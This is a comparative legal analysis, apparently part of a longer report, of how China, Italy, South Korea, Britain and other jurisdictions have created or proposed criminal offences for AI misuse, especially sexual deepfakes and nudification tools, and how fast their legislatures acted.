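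In interviews with the same reporter, Chen Wei and Chen Jingchun both opposed a major revision of the code. Chen Jingchun would rely for now on technical and ethical controls and wait to see how autonomous AI systems develop. Chen Wei calls his plan administrative rules first and criminal law as the backstop. Developers would have to register their algorithms and pass security assessments. Prosecutors would step in only after a serious breach that caused major harm, and the Supreme People's Court and the procuratorate would refine the details through interpretations.

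Chen Wei's plan respects the limits of criminal law, but it is not quite an alternative to new offences. The code has no article on releasing a model without an assessment, so criminal law would not provide a backstop for many breaches unless the legislature added an offence or the harm fitted an existing one. The plan may also meet resistance from industry because it depends on procedures before launch. A group at Zhejiang University published an expert draft of an AI Law in October 2026, and scholars told Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) ("Zhejiang University's Proposed AI Law Released") that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many such procedures.

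### Where legislation stands in December 2026

The Cybersecurity Law already has an article on AI. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes the draft at its second reading in October 2025. The draft included support for basic research, algorithms and computing infrastructure, along with better ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety regulation. The Standing Committee first read the bill in September and adopted it on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI article sets tasks for the state but gives developers no specific duty that they could breach, so it can hardly serve as the basis of a crime. The amendment also raised fines and other administrative penalties, but only for breaches of the law's other provisions.

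A separate cybercrime law is less advanced. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the State Council was preparing to submit a draft to the legislature. A cybercrime law need not create new crimes. The 2022 law against telecom and online fraud mainly gave duties and powers to banks, telecom companies and the police, and left the crimes to the criminal code.

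AI provisions are also appearing in laws on other subjects. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China's *中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）* (2026) ("Anti-Online-Violence Law, Draft for Comment") defined online violence as concentrated or persistent attacks on people's reputation, privacy, likeness and similar rights. Platforms would have to watch for attacks made with AI, trace their source and report them to the authorities. CCTV News's *预防惩治网络暴力，国家网信办公开征求意见* (2026) adds that the draft bans anyone from using AI for such attacks and sets heavier punishment for organisers and helpers. Heavier punishment presupposes another provision that already punishes the act, which for a deepfake meant to humiliate somebody would normally be the article on insult and defamation.

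Official language about the AI Law itself has become firmer during 2026.

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| March | Standing Committee | Strengthen research on AI legislation |
| March | Justice minister He Rong | Speed up research on legislation in AI and other fields |
| May | State Council | Accelerate comprehensive AI legislation |
| July | National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | Speed up the AI Law |
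| November | The same agency | Speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation |

IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) ("Planning Agency to Speed Up the AI Law") reported the July promise. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation") reported the November promise and noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. The planning agency also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so even the government's "comprehensive" statute would be one law among several. This fits an early consensus among scholars, described in Procuratorate Daily, against trying to cover everything with one law in a single step.

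Despite the promise to speed up AI legislation, Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) lists neither an AI law nor an amendment to the Criminal Law among the bills in the Standing Committee's plan for the year. The bills it lists cover road traffic, teachers, healthcare security, childcare and cross-border corruption. If the State Council submitted an AI Law in early 2027 and the bill took the usual six to fourteen months, it would pass between the summer of 2027 and the spring of 2028. The Cybersecurity Law amendment needed only two readings in two months, but it was a much smaller change.

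A thirteenth amendment to the Criminal Law does not appear to be before the legislature either. People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026) ("Legislative Affairs Commission Announces Bills for Review") lists the ten bills for the August session, which include no such amendment, no AI law and no cybercrime law. The criminal bill that 孙 and 李 reported from the November session amends the Criminal Procedure Law. It covers matters such as detention, defence lawyers, victims' rights and the seizure of property, and would not create any new crimes.

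In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on civil AI disputes that covers cloned faces and voices, invented facts and the use of personal data in training. The court deliberately left some questions open, including whether AI output can have copyright, and plans to guide judges through model cases until it has more experience, according to its *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) ("Technology Is No Exemption Card"). Judges can develop civil rules this way but have much less room to do so with crimes, because the legality principle requires the law to define an offence before the act.

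### Why an AI Law alone would probably create no crime

An AI Law's clause on criminal liability would probably refer to the Criminal Law, as such clauses usually do, so it would apply only to breaches that are already crimes.

If a future AI Law required developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release, and a company skipped the test, the regulator could fine it under that law. Prosecutors could not go further, because no article of the criminal code covers skipping a test. If a person died because of the untested model, prosecutors could consider the existing offence of negligently causing death, and the breach of the AI Law would help to prove carelessness, but the crime would be causing the death rather than skipping the test.

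An AI Law could still widen some existing crimes without creating new ones. If it imposed network-security duties on internet providers, for instance, a provider's managers could face prison under Article 286-1 if the provider defied a regulator's order to comply and a serious result followed. Article 225, on illegal business operations, might similarly apply if the law required a licence for some AI services and a company operated without one. In either case, the legislature would not have to vote on the Criminal Law, which is Zhang Mingkai's objection to blank offences.

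New AI offences are more likely to come through a numbered amendment to the Criminal Law than through the AI Law. In theory, the Standing Committee could write crimes and prison terms into the AI Law. Only statutes can create crimes under the Legislation Law, and the AI Law would be a statute. Article 101 of the Criminal Law also extends the code's general rules to other laws that carry criminal penalties. But drafters have kept new crimes out of regulatory statutes since 1997, and the scholars who want to change that have not persuaded the legislature.

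The amendment could come soon after the AI Law. The Standing Committee added the crime of destroying accounting records eight weeks after revising the Accounting Law, and the embryo offence ten weeks after passing the Biosecurity Law. The amendment could also come before the AI Law if the crime can be defined without relying on other rules. An article against publishing fabricated sexual images of real people could define the whole offence itself, as the embryo article does. But a court applying an article against careless development of AI would need the AI Law or some other set of rules to decide what careful development requires.

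## AI offences added one at a time in other countries

Italy, South Korea and Britain have each added offences for AI misuse without rewriting their criminal law. Italy put most of its offences into its penal code, South Korea amended a special statute on sexual crimes, and Britain used Acts that deal mainly with other subjects. South Korea and Britain were responding to fake sexual images. Italy's main offence covers any harmful deepfake, including a cloned voice.

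### Italy's rule on where crimes belong

Since 2018, Article 3-bis of the Italian penal code has required Parliament to create new crimes either by amending the code or by including them in a statute that governs a whole subject. Italian lawyers call this the reservation to the code. It is meant to keep crimes out of minor statutes, where few people would look for them. China's 1998 foreign-exchange decision would not have met this rule, because its new crime was neither in the code nor part of a general law on foreign exchange.

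The rule cannot really bind Parliament, because the code is an ordinary statute that a later statute can depart from, and the Constitution contains no such rule. In practice, the rule is an instruction to drafters.

Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general AI statute, mostly follows that instruction. It took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) ("Provisions and Delegations to the Government on Artificial Intelligence"). The government had presented the bill in 2024 to accompany the EU's AI Act, a regulation that sets safety requirements for AI systems. The Italian offences were therefore introduced as part of a comprehensive AI law, not in response to a single scandal.

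Fragasso (2025), writing in the criminal-law journal Sistema Penale, goes through the criminal provisions. Almost all of them change other statutes.

| Change | Where the text now stands | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful deepfakes | Penal code, Article 612-quater | 1 to 5 years |
| Using AI to commit any crime, under certain conditions | Penal code, Article 61 | Raises the penalty for that crime |
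| Interfering with political rights by AI deception | Penal code, Article 294 | 2 to 6 years instead of 1 to 5 |
| Spreading false information with AI to move prices | Civil code, Article 2637 | 2 to 7 years instead of 1 to 5 |
| Market manipulation with AI | Finance statute of 1998, Article 185 | 2 to 7 years instead of 2 to 12 |
| Unauthorised extraction of text or data from protected works | Copyright statute of 1941, Article 171 | Fine of €51 to €2,065 |

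The first three work like China's numbered amendments, and the Latin suffix in 612-quater serves the same purpose as the suffix in Article 286-1. The copyright offence is closer to what Zhang Mingkai wants for China, since the statute that governs the field contains both the prohibition and the punishment.

### The Italian deepfake offence

Italy's Article 612-quater punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by passing on, publishing or otherwise spreading, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices falsified or altered with AI. The material must be able to deceive people into thinking it is genuine, and the offender must act intentionally. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but can act without one if the victim is a child or otherwise incapable, or is a public authority targeted because of its functions.

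Before the law, Italy seems to have had no specific crime for sexual deepfakes of adults. Under an offence created in 2019, people who spread sexually explicit images without consent face one to six years in prison and a fine of €5,000 to €15,000. Fragasso doubts that this offence covers fakes, because the legislature expressly mentioned "virtual images" in the child pornography rules, where it wanted to include them. Spreading a real image still carries a heavier penalty than spreading a fake one.

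She welcomes Italy's new offence but criticises its requirement that harm actually occur. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish anyone who creates a sexual deepfake and makes it public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Italian prosecutors must therefore prove actual harm, which the directive does not require, and the article may not help a victim who learns of the image before it has done damage.

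The drafters probably chose general wording because they also had political deepfakes in mind, such as the fake video in which Ukraine's president told his people to surrender. Fragasso thinks the article fits these badly because, although they may harm the reputation of the person shown, the greater harm is to voters, whom the offence does not protect. She also considers "unjust harm" too vague for a criminal statute. Gaia Fiorinelli, whom she cites, calls the offence a clumsy symbolic reaction. Liu Yanhong described China's network offences in similar terms in 2017.

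The word "AI" causes a further difficulty. Law 132 borrows the AI Act's definition, which covers automated systems that work with varying degrees of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce an output. Fragasso notes that this probably includes old software that people don't usually think of as intelligent. She expects disputes in court over whether a defendant's program qualifies, especially if he got it illegally. The offence also does not cover a forger who makes the same picture by hand in an ordinary image editor, although the harm to the victim is identical.

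The borrowed definition ties an Italian crime to an EU regulation. Picotti, another Italian criminal lawyer, starts his analysis of the law with this dependence. If the EU changed the definition, the scope of the Italian offence might change too, without the Italian parliament voting on criminal law. The objection to China's blank offences is similar.

The new article did not end the political debate. According to a bill in the lower house (Camera dei deputati, 2025), the 2019 offence and the data-protection authority's emergency powers do not fully cover the organised production and sharing of deepfakes, and removal is still too slow.

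### Aggravation by AI, and a penalty that fell

The aggravating circumstance in Article 61 applies to any crime, but only if AI was an insidious means, made it harder for the victim or the authorities to resist, or worsened the consequences. In a case reported in February 2025, fraudsters imitated the voice of Guido Crosetto, the defence minister, and persuaded business owners to pay supposed ransoms for kidnapped journalists. This was already fraud in Italy, as Wu's phone scam was in China. If the same fraud were committed after October 2025, a court could also raise the sentence because of the cloned voice.

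For market manipulation and the other two specific crimes in the table, the use of AI is enough by itself. Fragasso is not convinced, because the broad definition of AI includes tools that are no more dangerous than ordinary ones. She also points out that a trading algorithm may choose its own strategy, and the trader may then lack the intent the crime requires.

Spreading the changes across separate texts led to drafting errors. The legislature numbered the AI circumstance in Article 61 as 11-decies, which a security decree of April 2025 had already used for crimes committed in and around railway stations. The code contained two items with the same number for a few days, until the official journal corrected the mistake on 17 October 2025 and renumbered the AI item 11-undecies.

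The error on market manipulation is more serious. A trader who manipulates a market faces two to twelve years in prison without AI but two to seven with it, so the intended aggravation lowers the maximum by five years. Fragasso regards this as an obvious oversight. It probably arose because a 2005 statute doubled the penalties for such crimes without changing the text of Article 185, which still lists one to six years. Anyone who read only the article would have thought two to seven was an increase.

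Liu Xianquan's proposal to add "technology" to the list of unfair advantages in Article 182 of China's Criminal Law would not carry this risk, because it would not change the penalty.

### Crimes delegated to the Italian government

Law 132 also gave the government twelve months to write further offences by decree. One group would cover people who fail to adopt or update safety measures when they produce, market or professionally use AI systems. Negligence would be enough, provided the failure created a concrete danger to life, public or individual safety, or national security. This is close to the AI accident crime that some Chinese writers propose, but it would not require anyone to be hurt.

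Fragasso broadly supports an offence of this kind, since producers and users might otherwise escape all responsibility. But a judge would still have to find that the missing measure caused the danger, which is hard to show if nobody can explain why the system behaved as it did. She is more critical of the delegation, because one of its criteria lets the government decide which conduct deserves punishment. She considers this a grave breach of the principle that only the legislature defines crimes. China's State Council could not receive such a power, because the Legislation Law bars the delegation of legislative power over crime.

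The government must also consider how much control a person actually had over the system. Fragasso warns that an employee assigned to supervise an AI system could become a scapegoat, with a duty to control it but no real means of doing so. Several Italian scholars would hold supervisors liable only for gross negligence, but Fragasso doubts that a special rule for AI supervisors would be fair to everyone else.

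### South Korea's amendment after the Telegram scandal

South Korea's trigger was much more sudden. Dawn (2024) describes an outcry over group chats on the messaging app Telegram in which users made and shared sexual deepfakes. Police said most victims and perpetrators were teenagers. The number of cases reported in schools more than doubled from late August to early September 2024, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Gendered Battle Over Digital Sexual Abuse in South Korea*.

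South Korea already punished making sexual deepfakes under Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes, but only if the maker intended to distribute them, according to CBS News. The National Assembly's legislation committee approved an amendment on 25 September, the full Assembly passed it the next day, and the Cabinet approved it on 10 October.

| Conduct | Before | After |
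|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake | Up to 5 years, with intent to distribute | Up to 7 years, with or without that intent |
| Using sexual deepfakes for profit | No minimum sentence | At least 3 years |
| Buying, possessing, storing or viewing one | No offence in Article 14-2 | Up to 3 years, or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,500) |

Daum's *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn* reports the new minimum sentence for offences committed for profit. Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* reports that the maximum sentence of seven years matches the maximum for illegal filming. Unlike Italy, South Korea thus treats fake and secretly filmed images alike.

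During the committee debate, members added the word "knowingly" to the new offence because they worried that it would catch people who opened a file or scrolled through a chat without knowing what it contained. The Korea Times (2024) reports that both main parties supported the change. The courts will still have to decide what shows knowledge. A member of a chat group with an explicit title would have trouble claiming ignorance. Someone who believed the images were real is a harder case, because he knew that they were sexual but not that they were fake.

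The old version of the law was already enough to punish the worst offenders. In October 2024 a Seoul court sentenced the main defendant in a case about fake images of Seoul National University students to ten years in prison, for acts committed before the amendment. The change mattered more for people who made images and kept them, and for people who viewed them. Many of these people are minors. Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials* identifies a major difficulty: teenage offenders often do not realise they are committing a serious crime, and a maximum of seven years will deter few people who do not know that the crime exists.

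Like China's separate laws of the 1980s, Korea's Act on Special Cases is a criminal statute outside the general code. But Korea's National Assembly keeps one statute on sexual crimes and amends it, whereas China's Standing Committee passed a new text for each subject and left the old ones in place. A Korean lawyer can find the current rule on deepfakes in the latest version of Article 14-2, much as a Chinese lawyer reads an amended article of the code.

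The offences are still spread across more than one statute. On 25 September the same committee also passed changes to the act protecting children against sexual crimes and the act on preventing sexual violence. A fake image of a 15-year-old can fall under both the child-protection act and Article 14-2, so prosecutors may have to choose between two definitions and two sets of penalties.

Police also needed new powers to investigate the new crime. In November 2024 all 281 Assembly members present voted to let police work undercover in digital sex crimes against adults, according to The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults* (2024). The government also planned to make platforms block suspected deepfakes before asking the broadcasting regulator to review them, and remove illegal ones within 24 hours of the regulator's request. These steps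 came before the Assembly passed South Korea's general AI statute that December.

### Britain's offences on intimate images

Britain has no criminal code. Parliament creates crimes in ordinary Acts, and usually writes a new sexual offence into the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which works as a partial code for England and Wales. The amending Act can be about almost any subject.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate image, real or fake, without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a statute mostly about data, made it an offence to create a fake one without consent. *Non-consensual intimate images*, a summary by the law firm JMW, has to cite both Acts to explain the law on these images.

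The House of Lords agreed to an amendment on the creation offence on 5 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. The bill received royal assent and became an Act on 19 June. But many British provisions take effect only when a minister signs an order, and no minister signed one for this offence until 2026.

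The government's priorities then changed because of a scandal in which users of Grok, the AI tool on Elon Musk's platform X, produced partly undressed images of real women and children. Helen Holder, a partner at the law firm Kangs, connects the new offences to the public criticism that followed, which also led the regulator Ofcom to open an investigation. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) says critics had accused the government of acting too slowly. On 15 January 2026 a minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), and the offence took effect on 6 February, more than seven months after Parliament had passed it.

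The offence covers anyone who intentionally creates a "purported intimate image" of another adult, or asks someone else to create one, without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. Prosecutors do not have to prove a sexual or malicious motive, harm, or any plan to share the image. A purported image appears to be a photograph or film of the person but is not, or is only partly one. The definition does not mention AI, so the offence, unlike the Italian one, also covers fakes made by hand. Only magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious crimes, can try it.

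IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several police investigations into images made with Grok have stalled because officers could not identify the suspects, obtain data from X or pursue people overseas. Rewording the offence would not solve these problems.

Older crimes also still matter. Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (November 2026) described the conviction of a man who stalked a childhood friend with fake accounts, threatening packages and AI-made intimate images. The victim had suspected her former partner and confided in the real stalker. DNA evidence led to the conviction, so the case depended on traditional police work as much as on any digital trace.

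### Britain's offences on the tools

Parliament went further in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a "thing", including a program or an online service, for use in generating fake intimate images. Section 99 adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act as Section 66I, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison.

The ban on these "nudification" tools was a late addition to the bill. Baroness Bertin proposed an amendment while a House of Lords committee was examining it, and ministers announced a government version on 23 February 2026 in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The bill became law on 29 April and the ban took effect on 29 June. The Home Office's ten-page guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), appeared only on 15 October.

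Liability depends on an objective test of whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant was supplying the tool for this use. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability by claiming to have hoped for harmless customers, but has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown.

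Suppose a company called Brightframe sells a general image editor with a filter against nudity that some users get round. A reasonable person would probably not think that Brightframe supplies the editor for making fake nudes, and the filter would support its defence. If Brightframe then advertises an "undress" button, supplying the same software becomes a crime. In the Alien Chat case, Chinese courts had to decide whether developers "make" what users request. That question doesn't arise under the English offence for fake nudes, because the crime is supplying the tool, whoever makes the image.

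A parallel offence deals with AI tools for making images of child sexual abuse. It carries up to five years in prison and also covers possession. A person accused of possessing or supplying such a tool has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. The offence was still not in force in the August 2026 copy of the Act. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) stresses that only some provisions took effect in June.

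| Offence | Created by | Text now in | Maximum sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image, real or fake | Online Safety Act 2023 | Sexual Offences Act 2003, s 66B | 2 years in the gravest forms | In force |
| Creating or requesting a fake one of an adult | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Sexual Offences Act 2003, ss 66E and 66F | Magistrates' courts only | In force since 6 February 2026 |
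| Making or supplying a nudification tool | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Sexual Offences Act 2003, s 66I | 3 years | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Three statutes, one for each legal system | 5 years | Not in force in August 2026 |
| Running or helping an internet service in order to facilitate child abuse | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | The same Act, s 77 | 10 years | Not in force in August 2026 |

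Most of these offences resemble China's numbered amendments because they become part of an existing statute. Section 77 is a standalone offence in the Act that created it, as were the crimes in China's separate laws.

The delay over the child-abuse tools matters less because the images themselves have long been illegal. In 1994 Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", a term meant for pictures altered by computer that also fits AI images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports such material, still counted more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The older law lets police charge people who make or keep the pictures, but it does not directly cover those who sell the software.

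The older law was so broad that developers could not create or possess such images even to check whether their models could produce them. This kept them from testing their safeguards properly. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* presents an exemption as the remedy. The nudification ban could cause a similar problem. Its special defences cover crime prevention, the security services and Ofcom, but none is specifically for an academic who builds such a tool to study it. She would have to argue that a reasonable person would see her purpose differently, or that she had taken all reasonable steps against misuse.

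The 2026 Act also fixed problems with older offences. The government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists a longer time limit for prosecuting an intimate-image offence and court orders to delete images. Until the power to make these orders takes effect, a court cannot use it to make someone convicted of creating a fake delete the image. The Act also requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report.

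### Different definitions in one country

The offence on child-abuse image generators has three versions, for England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland. Parliament passed them together in consecutive sections, but they define the forbidden images differently. The first two cover tools for making indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, and also "prohibited images", which include obscene drawings and cartoons. The Scottish version covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs. Once the offences take effect, a person who adapts a model to draw cartoons of child abuse will commit this offence in England but not in Scotland.

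The rules on adults differ even more. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026), reported in August 2026 that Scotland had only recently consulted on an offence of creating intimate images. Northern Ireland's justice minister planned to add offences of creating, requesting, sharing and threatening to share sexual deepfakes to a bill that is again mainly about another subject, sentencing.

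Bailie's survey can be used to compare how various countries treat making a fake sexual image of an adult colleague without showing it to anyone. In China, this is probably not a crime.

| Place | Is making and keeping the image a crime? | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes | Magistrates' courts only |
| Scotland and Northern Ireland | Planned or under consultation in August 2026 | None yet |
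| South Korea | Yes | 7 years |
| Italy | No, Article 612-quater requires spreading and harm | None |
| Australia, federal law | No, the law covers transmission | None |
| Victoria, Australia | Yes | 3 years |
| South Australia | Yes | 2 years |
| United States, federal law | No, the law covers publishing and threats to publish | None |
| Florida | Yes | 5 years |
| Texas | Yes | 1 year |
| Netherlands | Yes | 1 year |

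Bailie attributes the variety partly to the need for each new offence to fit the criminal law around it. That is a fair explanation for the different penalties, but it does less to explain why only some laws cover the person who makes the image. That depends on whether the legislature thinks the harm begins when the image is made or when it is released. The EU directive only requires member states to criminalise release, and they have until June 2027 to comply.

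The laws also differ on whether they cover audio. Italy's offence includes falsified voices, and New South Wales recently made it a crime to create intimate audio of someone without consent. The English offences cover only images, so a fake sexual recording in a colleague's voice could be prosecuted only as another crime, such as harassment.

In a federation, federal and state offences can cover the same conduct. Under Australian federal law, transmitting sexual deepfakes carries up to six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made them. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reported in October that William Yeates, who turned a teenage girl's graduation photograph into pornography and shared it, was the first person sentenced under this law. The court in South Australia gave him two years and three months but released him on conditions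 because the judge found no malicious motive. Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) adds that the victim told the court the images were fake but their effect on her was real.

His sentence was longer than the two-year maximum for South Australia's own new offence. The choice between federal and state charges for similar conduct could therefore decide how severely a court can punish the offender.

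### Identity fraud in Maryland and a new code in Vietnam

The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2025) records a bill aimed at a different harm. HB 184 would extend the state's identity fraud law to certain uses of AI and deepfakes. It would cover people who use someone's personal information, or a deepfake, to cause physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damage. The maximum penalty would be five years in prison and a $10,000 fine for one victim, and ten years and $15,000 for two or more.

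The same proposal did not pass in the 2025 session. Its sponsor filed it again on 1 November 2025, with a matching bill in the state senate, and a House committee heard it on 3 February 2026. The bill would take effect on 1 October 2026. It would resemble a Chinese numbered amendment in form, because it extends an existing crime to cover a new method.

Requiring a harmful purpose narrows the offence and may also protect it in court. The US Supreme Court held in 2012 that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects even some deliberate lies. A law that punishes only fakes intended to injure somebody has a better chance of surviving than one that punishes every realistic fake, which would invite a challenge from satirists. But the Maryland bill could overlap with the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult with up to two years in prison.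 The same person might face five years under Maryland law if prosecutors could prove that he meant to cause serious distress.

Vietnam is revising its whole penal code, as China did in 1997. According to VNA's *NA Standing Committee focuses on four major issues in Penal Code revision* (2026), the government says that after nearly ten years some articles fail to cover new kinds of dangerous conduct and others conflict with specialised laws or treaties. The draft adds nine offences in fields including cybersecurity and high technology, and adds new acts to existing crimes involving information technology. The published summaries mention no offence specifically about AI, although Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025.

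The provision most relevant to AI developers reduces liability. VNA's *Amendments to bills aim to close loopholes in criminal laws* (2026) explains that the draft widens the grounds for exempting people from criminal responsibility for harm they cause while researching, testing or applying new technology, including in controlled trials. Drafters who add one offence at a time can easily forget such an exemption, as happened in Britain with the testing of image models.

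When legislators revise a whole code at once, a new offence about technology has to wait until they agree on the rest of the draft. The draft that the National Assembly discussed on 20 August 2026 would also abolish the death penalty for six of the ten crimes that still carry it, and roughly double fines and monetary thresholds throughout the code. The chairman of the Assembly's legal committee, Phan Chi Hieu, supported a full revision but warned that it would affect every area of social life.

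## What the cases show about speed and central control

In most of these cases China did not legislate faster than other countries, though people often assume it does because its Standing Committee can pass a new crime at a single meeting. The table counts the time to each law from the event that most plainly prompted it, or from the bill or amendment where no event stands out.

| Law | Count starts from | Months to the vote | Further months until in force |
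|---|---|---|---|
| China, serious crime | Deng's talk, July 1983 | 1.5 | 0 |
| China, false VAT invoices | New VAT system, January 1994 | 22 | 0 |
| China, foreign-exchange fraud | Asian financial crisis, July 1997 | 18 | 0 |
| China, terrorism (Amendment III) | Attacks of September 2001 | 3.5 | 0 |
| China, gene-edited embryos | He Jiankui's announcement, November 2018 | 25 | 2 |
| South Korea, viewing or possessing deepfakes | Telegram scandal, August 2024 | 1 | Under 1 |
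| Britain, nudification tools | Grok scandal, around January 2026 | 4 | 2 |
| Britain, creating fake intimate images | Lords amendment, February 2025 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Italy, harmful deepfakes | Government bill, May 2024 | 16 | Under 1 |

South Korea voted sooner after its scandal than China did in any of its five cases. Both fast Chinese laws concerned public security. In 1983 the campaign had begun before the vote. In 2001 the UN Security Council had ordered states to act against terrorism and report on their progress. China reported on 24 December that it was considering tougher criminal provisions, and the Standing Committee adopted them five days later, according to a supplement in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 4 January 2002 from the Chairman* (2002).

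The foreign rows make other countries look a little faster than they are, because they include only laws that passed. Maryland's bill on deepfake identity fraud failed in 2025 and had to start again, and in August 2026 Scotland and Northern Ireland still had no offence of creating a sexual deepfake.

In China the usual problem is delay. Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, found that 48% of Chinese laws do not pass within the period set in the legislature's plans, and that about 12% take more than ten years. His abstract, in NPC Observer's *Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System* (2018), attributes the differences in timing to divisions within the ruling coalition and sudden surges of public attention. His figures cover laws in general. Amendments to the criminal code probably pass faster, since one office drafts them, but the embryo offence also took a long time.

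### Waiting for a place on the agenda

The embryo offence took 25 months, 19 before the first reading and 6 after it. NPC Observer lists Amendment XI in the Standing Committee's annual plans for both 2019 and 2020, so the committee apparently hoped to start in 2019 but did not. The offence is a single short article that did not need 19 months to write, so most of that time probably went on the rest of the amendment or on waiting for a place on the committee's agenda.

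The pandemic may have helped create the opportunity for the 2020 amendment. Cao's *Draft adds criminal scenarios* (2020) presented the June 2020 draft as part of the response to COVID-19, with new charges for people who defied disease-control measures. The bill also responded to other recent scandals, two of which NPC Observer's *NPCSC Passes New Criminal Law Amendment, Revises National Defense Law* (2020) describes. Reports had revealed that identity thieves took hundreds of school leavers' university places between 1999 and 2006, and the amendment made this a crime. In late 2019 a 13-year-old boy murdered a 10-year-old girl and was too young to prosecute, so the amendment lowered the age of criminal responsibility to 12 for the most serious violent crimes. The second change took little more than a year because the killing happened shortly before the bill was ready.

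By contrast, the draft Civil Code gained its clause on human genes and embryos within five months of He's announcement, because the draft was already between readings. How quickly a narrow rule advances depends on the bill it is added to. Britain similarly added its deepfake offences to data and policing bills that were already before Parliament.

Once the Standing Committee has a bill, the time it takes varies with how much the leadership wants it.

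| Bill | First reading | Vote | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment IX | 27 October 2014 | 29 August 2015 | 10 months |
| Criminal Procedure Law amendment | 25 April 2018 | 26 October 2018 | 6 months |
| Amendment XI | 28 June 2020 | 26 December 2020 | 6 months |
| Hong Kong national security law | 18 June 2020 | 30 June 2020 | 12 days |
| Amendment XII | 25 July 2023 | 29 December 2023 | 5 months |
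| Law against cross-border corruption | 25 August 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 10 weeks |

The Hong Kong law was exceptional because the full NPC had authorised it on 28 May, a decision that Shen Chunyao's explanation of the bill presented as the first step in the Party leadership's two-step plan. The corruption law is a better guide to what an urgent but ordinary bill needs. Its dates come from Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) and a later Xinhua report on the closing session.

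The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 mentions "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" only among its preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies are to research and draft. An AI bill could still get a first reading quickly. Amendment IX was also just a backup project in the 2014 plan, according to NPC Observer, and had its first reading that October. The 2026 plan also lets the committee take up unlisted bills that carry out Party decisions.

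### What haste cost

The 1983 decision is the clearest example of harm from speed. It came within 45 days of Deng's talk and raised the maximum penalty for six groups of crimes to death. The NPC did not repeal it for 14 years, and the repeal could not undo the executions.

Among the other cases, slower laws were not reliably better. The invoice decision came 22 months after the new tax, and its drafters still left out the purpose requirement that courts argued about until 2024. Italy had 16 months, yet its Parliament gave two items in the penal code the same number and accidentally lowered the maximum penalty for market manipulation. Amendment IX had three readings over ten months, but the assisting offence it created still caused trouble, mainly because of later interpretations and police campaigns that more debate on the text might not have prevented.

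Amending the law in one month had fewer drawbacks for South Korea than might be expected, because the Assembly was changing an article that already defined a sexual deepfake. The committee still had time to add the word "knowingly". Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, reports a later bill that would widen the law to cover sexual images of people who do not exist. The harm would be different, since no real person is exposed.

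Enforcement has been harder than legislation. South Korean police recorded 1,553 deepfake offences in a 2025 crackdown, 35.2% of the online sex crimes they detected (Jung 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). Officials at the forum where police presented these figures said that foreign platforms and easy-to-use AI tools made it harder to remove deepfakes and punish offenders. A Seoul police officer quoted in the Hankyoreh (2026) said deepfake victimisation rose 227.2% in 2025. Part of the rise may reflect the wider legal definition of the offence and greater willingness to report, so it is weak evidence that the law failed. But nearly half of the 3,557 suspects arrested in the crackdown were teenagers, who often do not know how serious the crime is.

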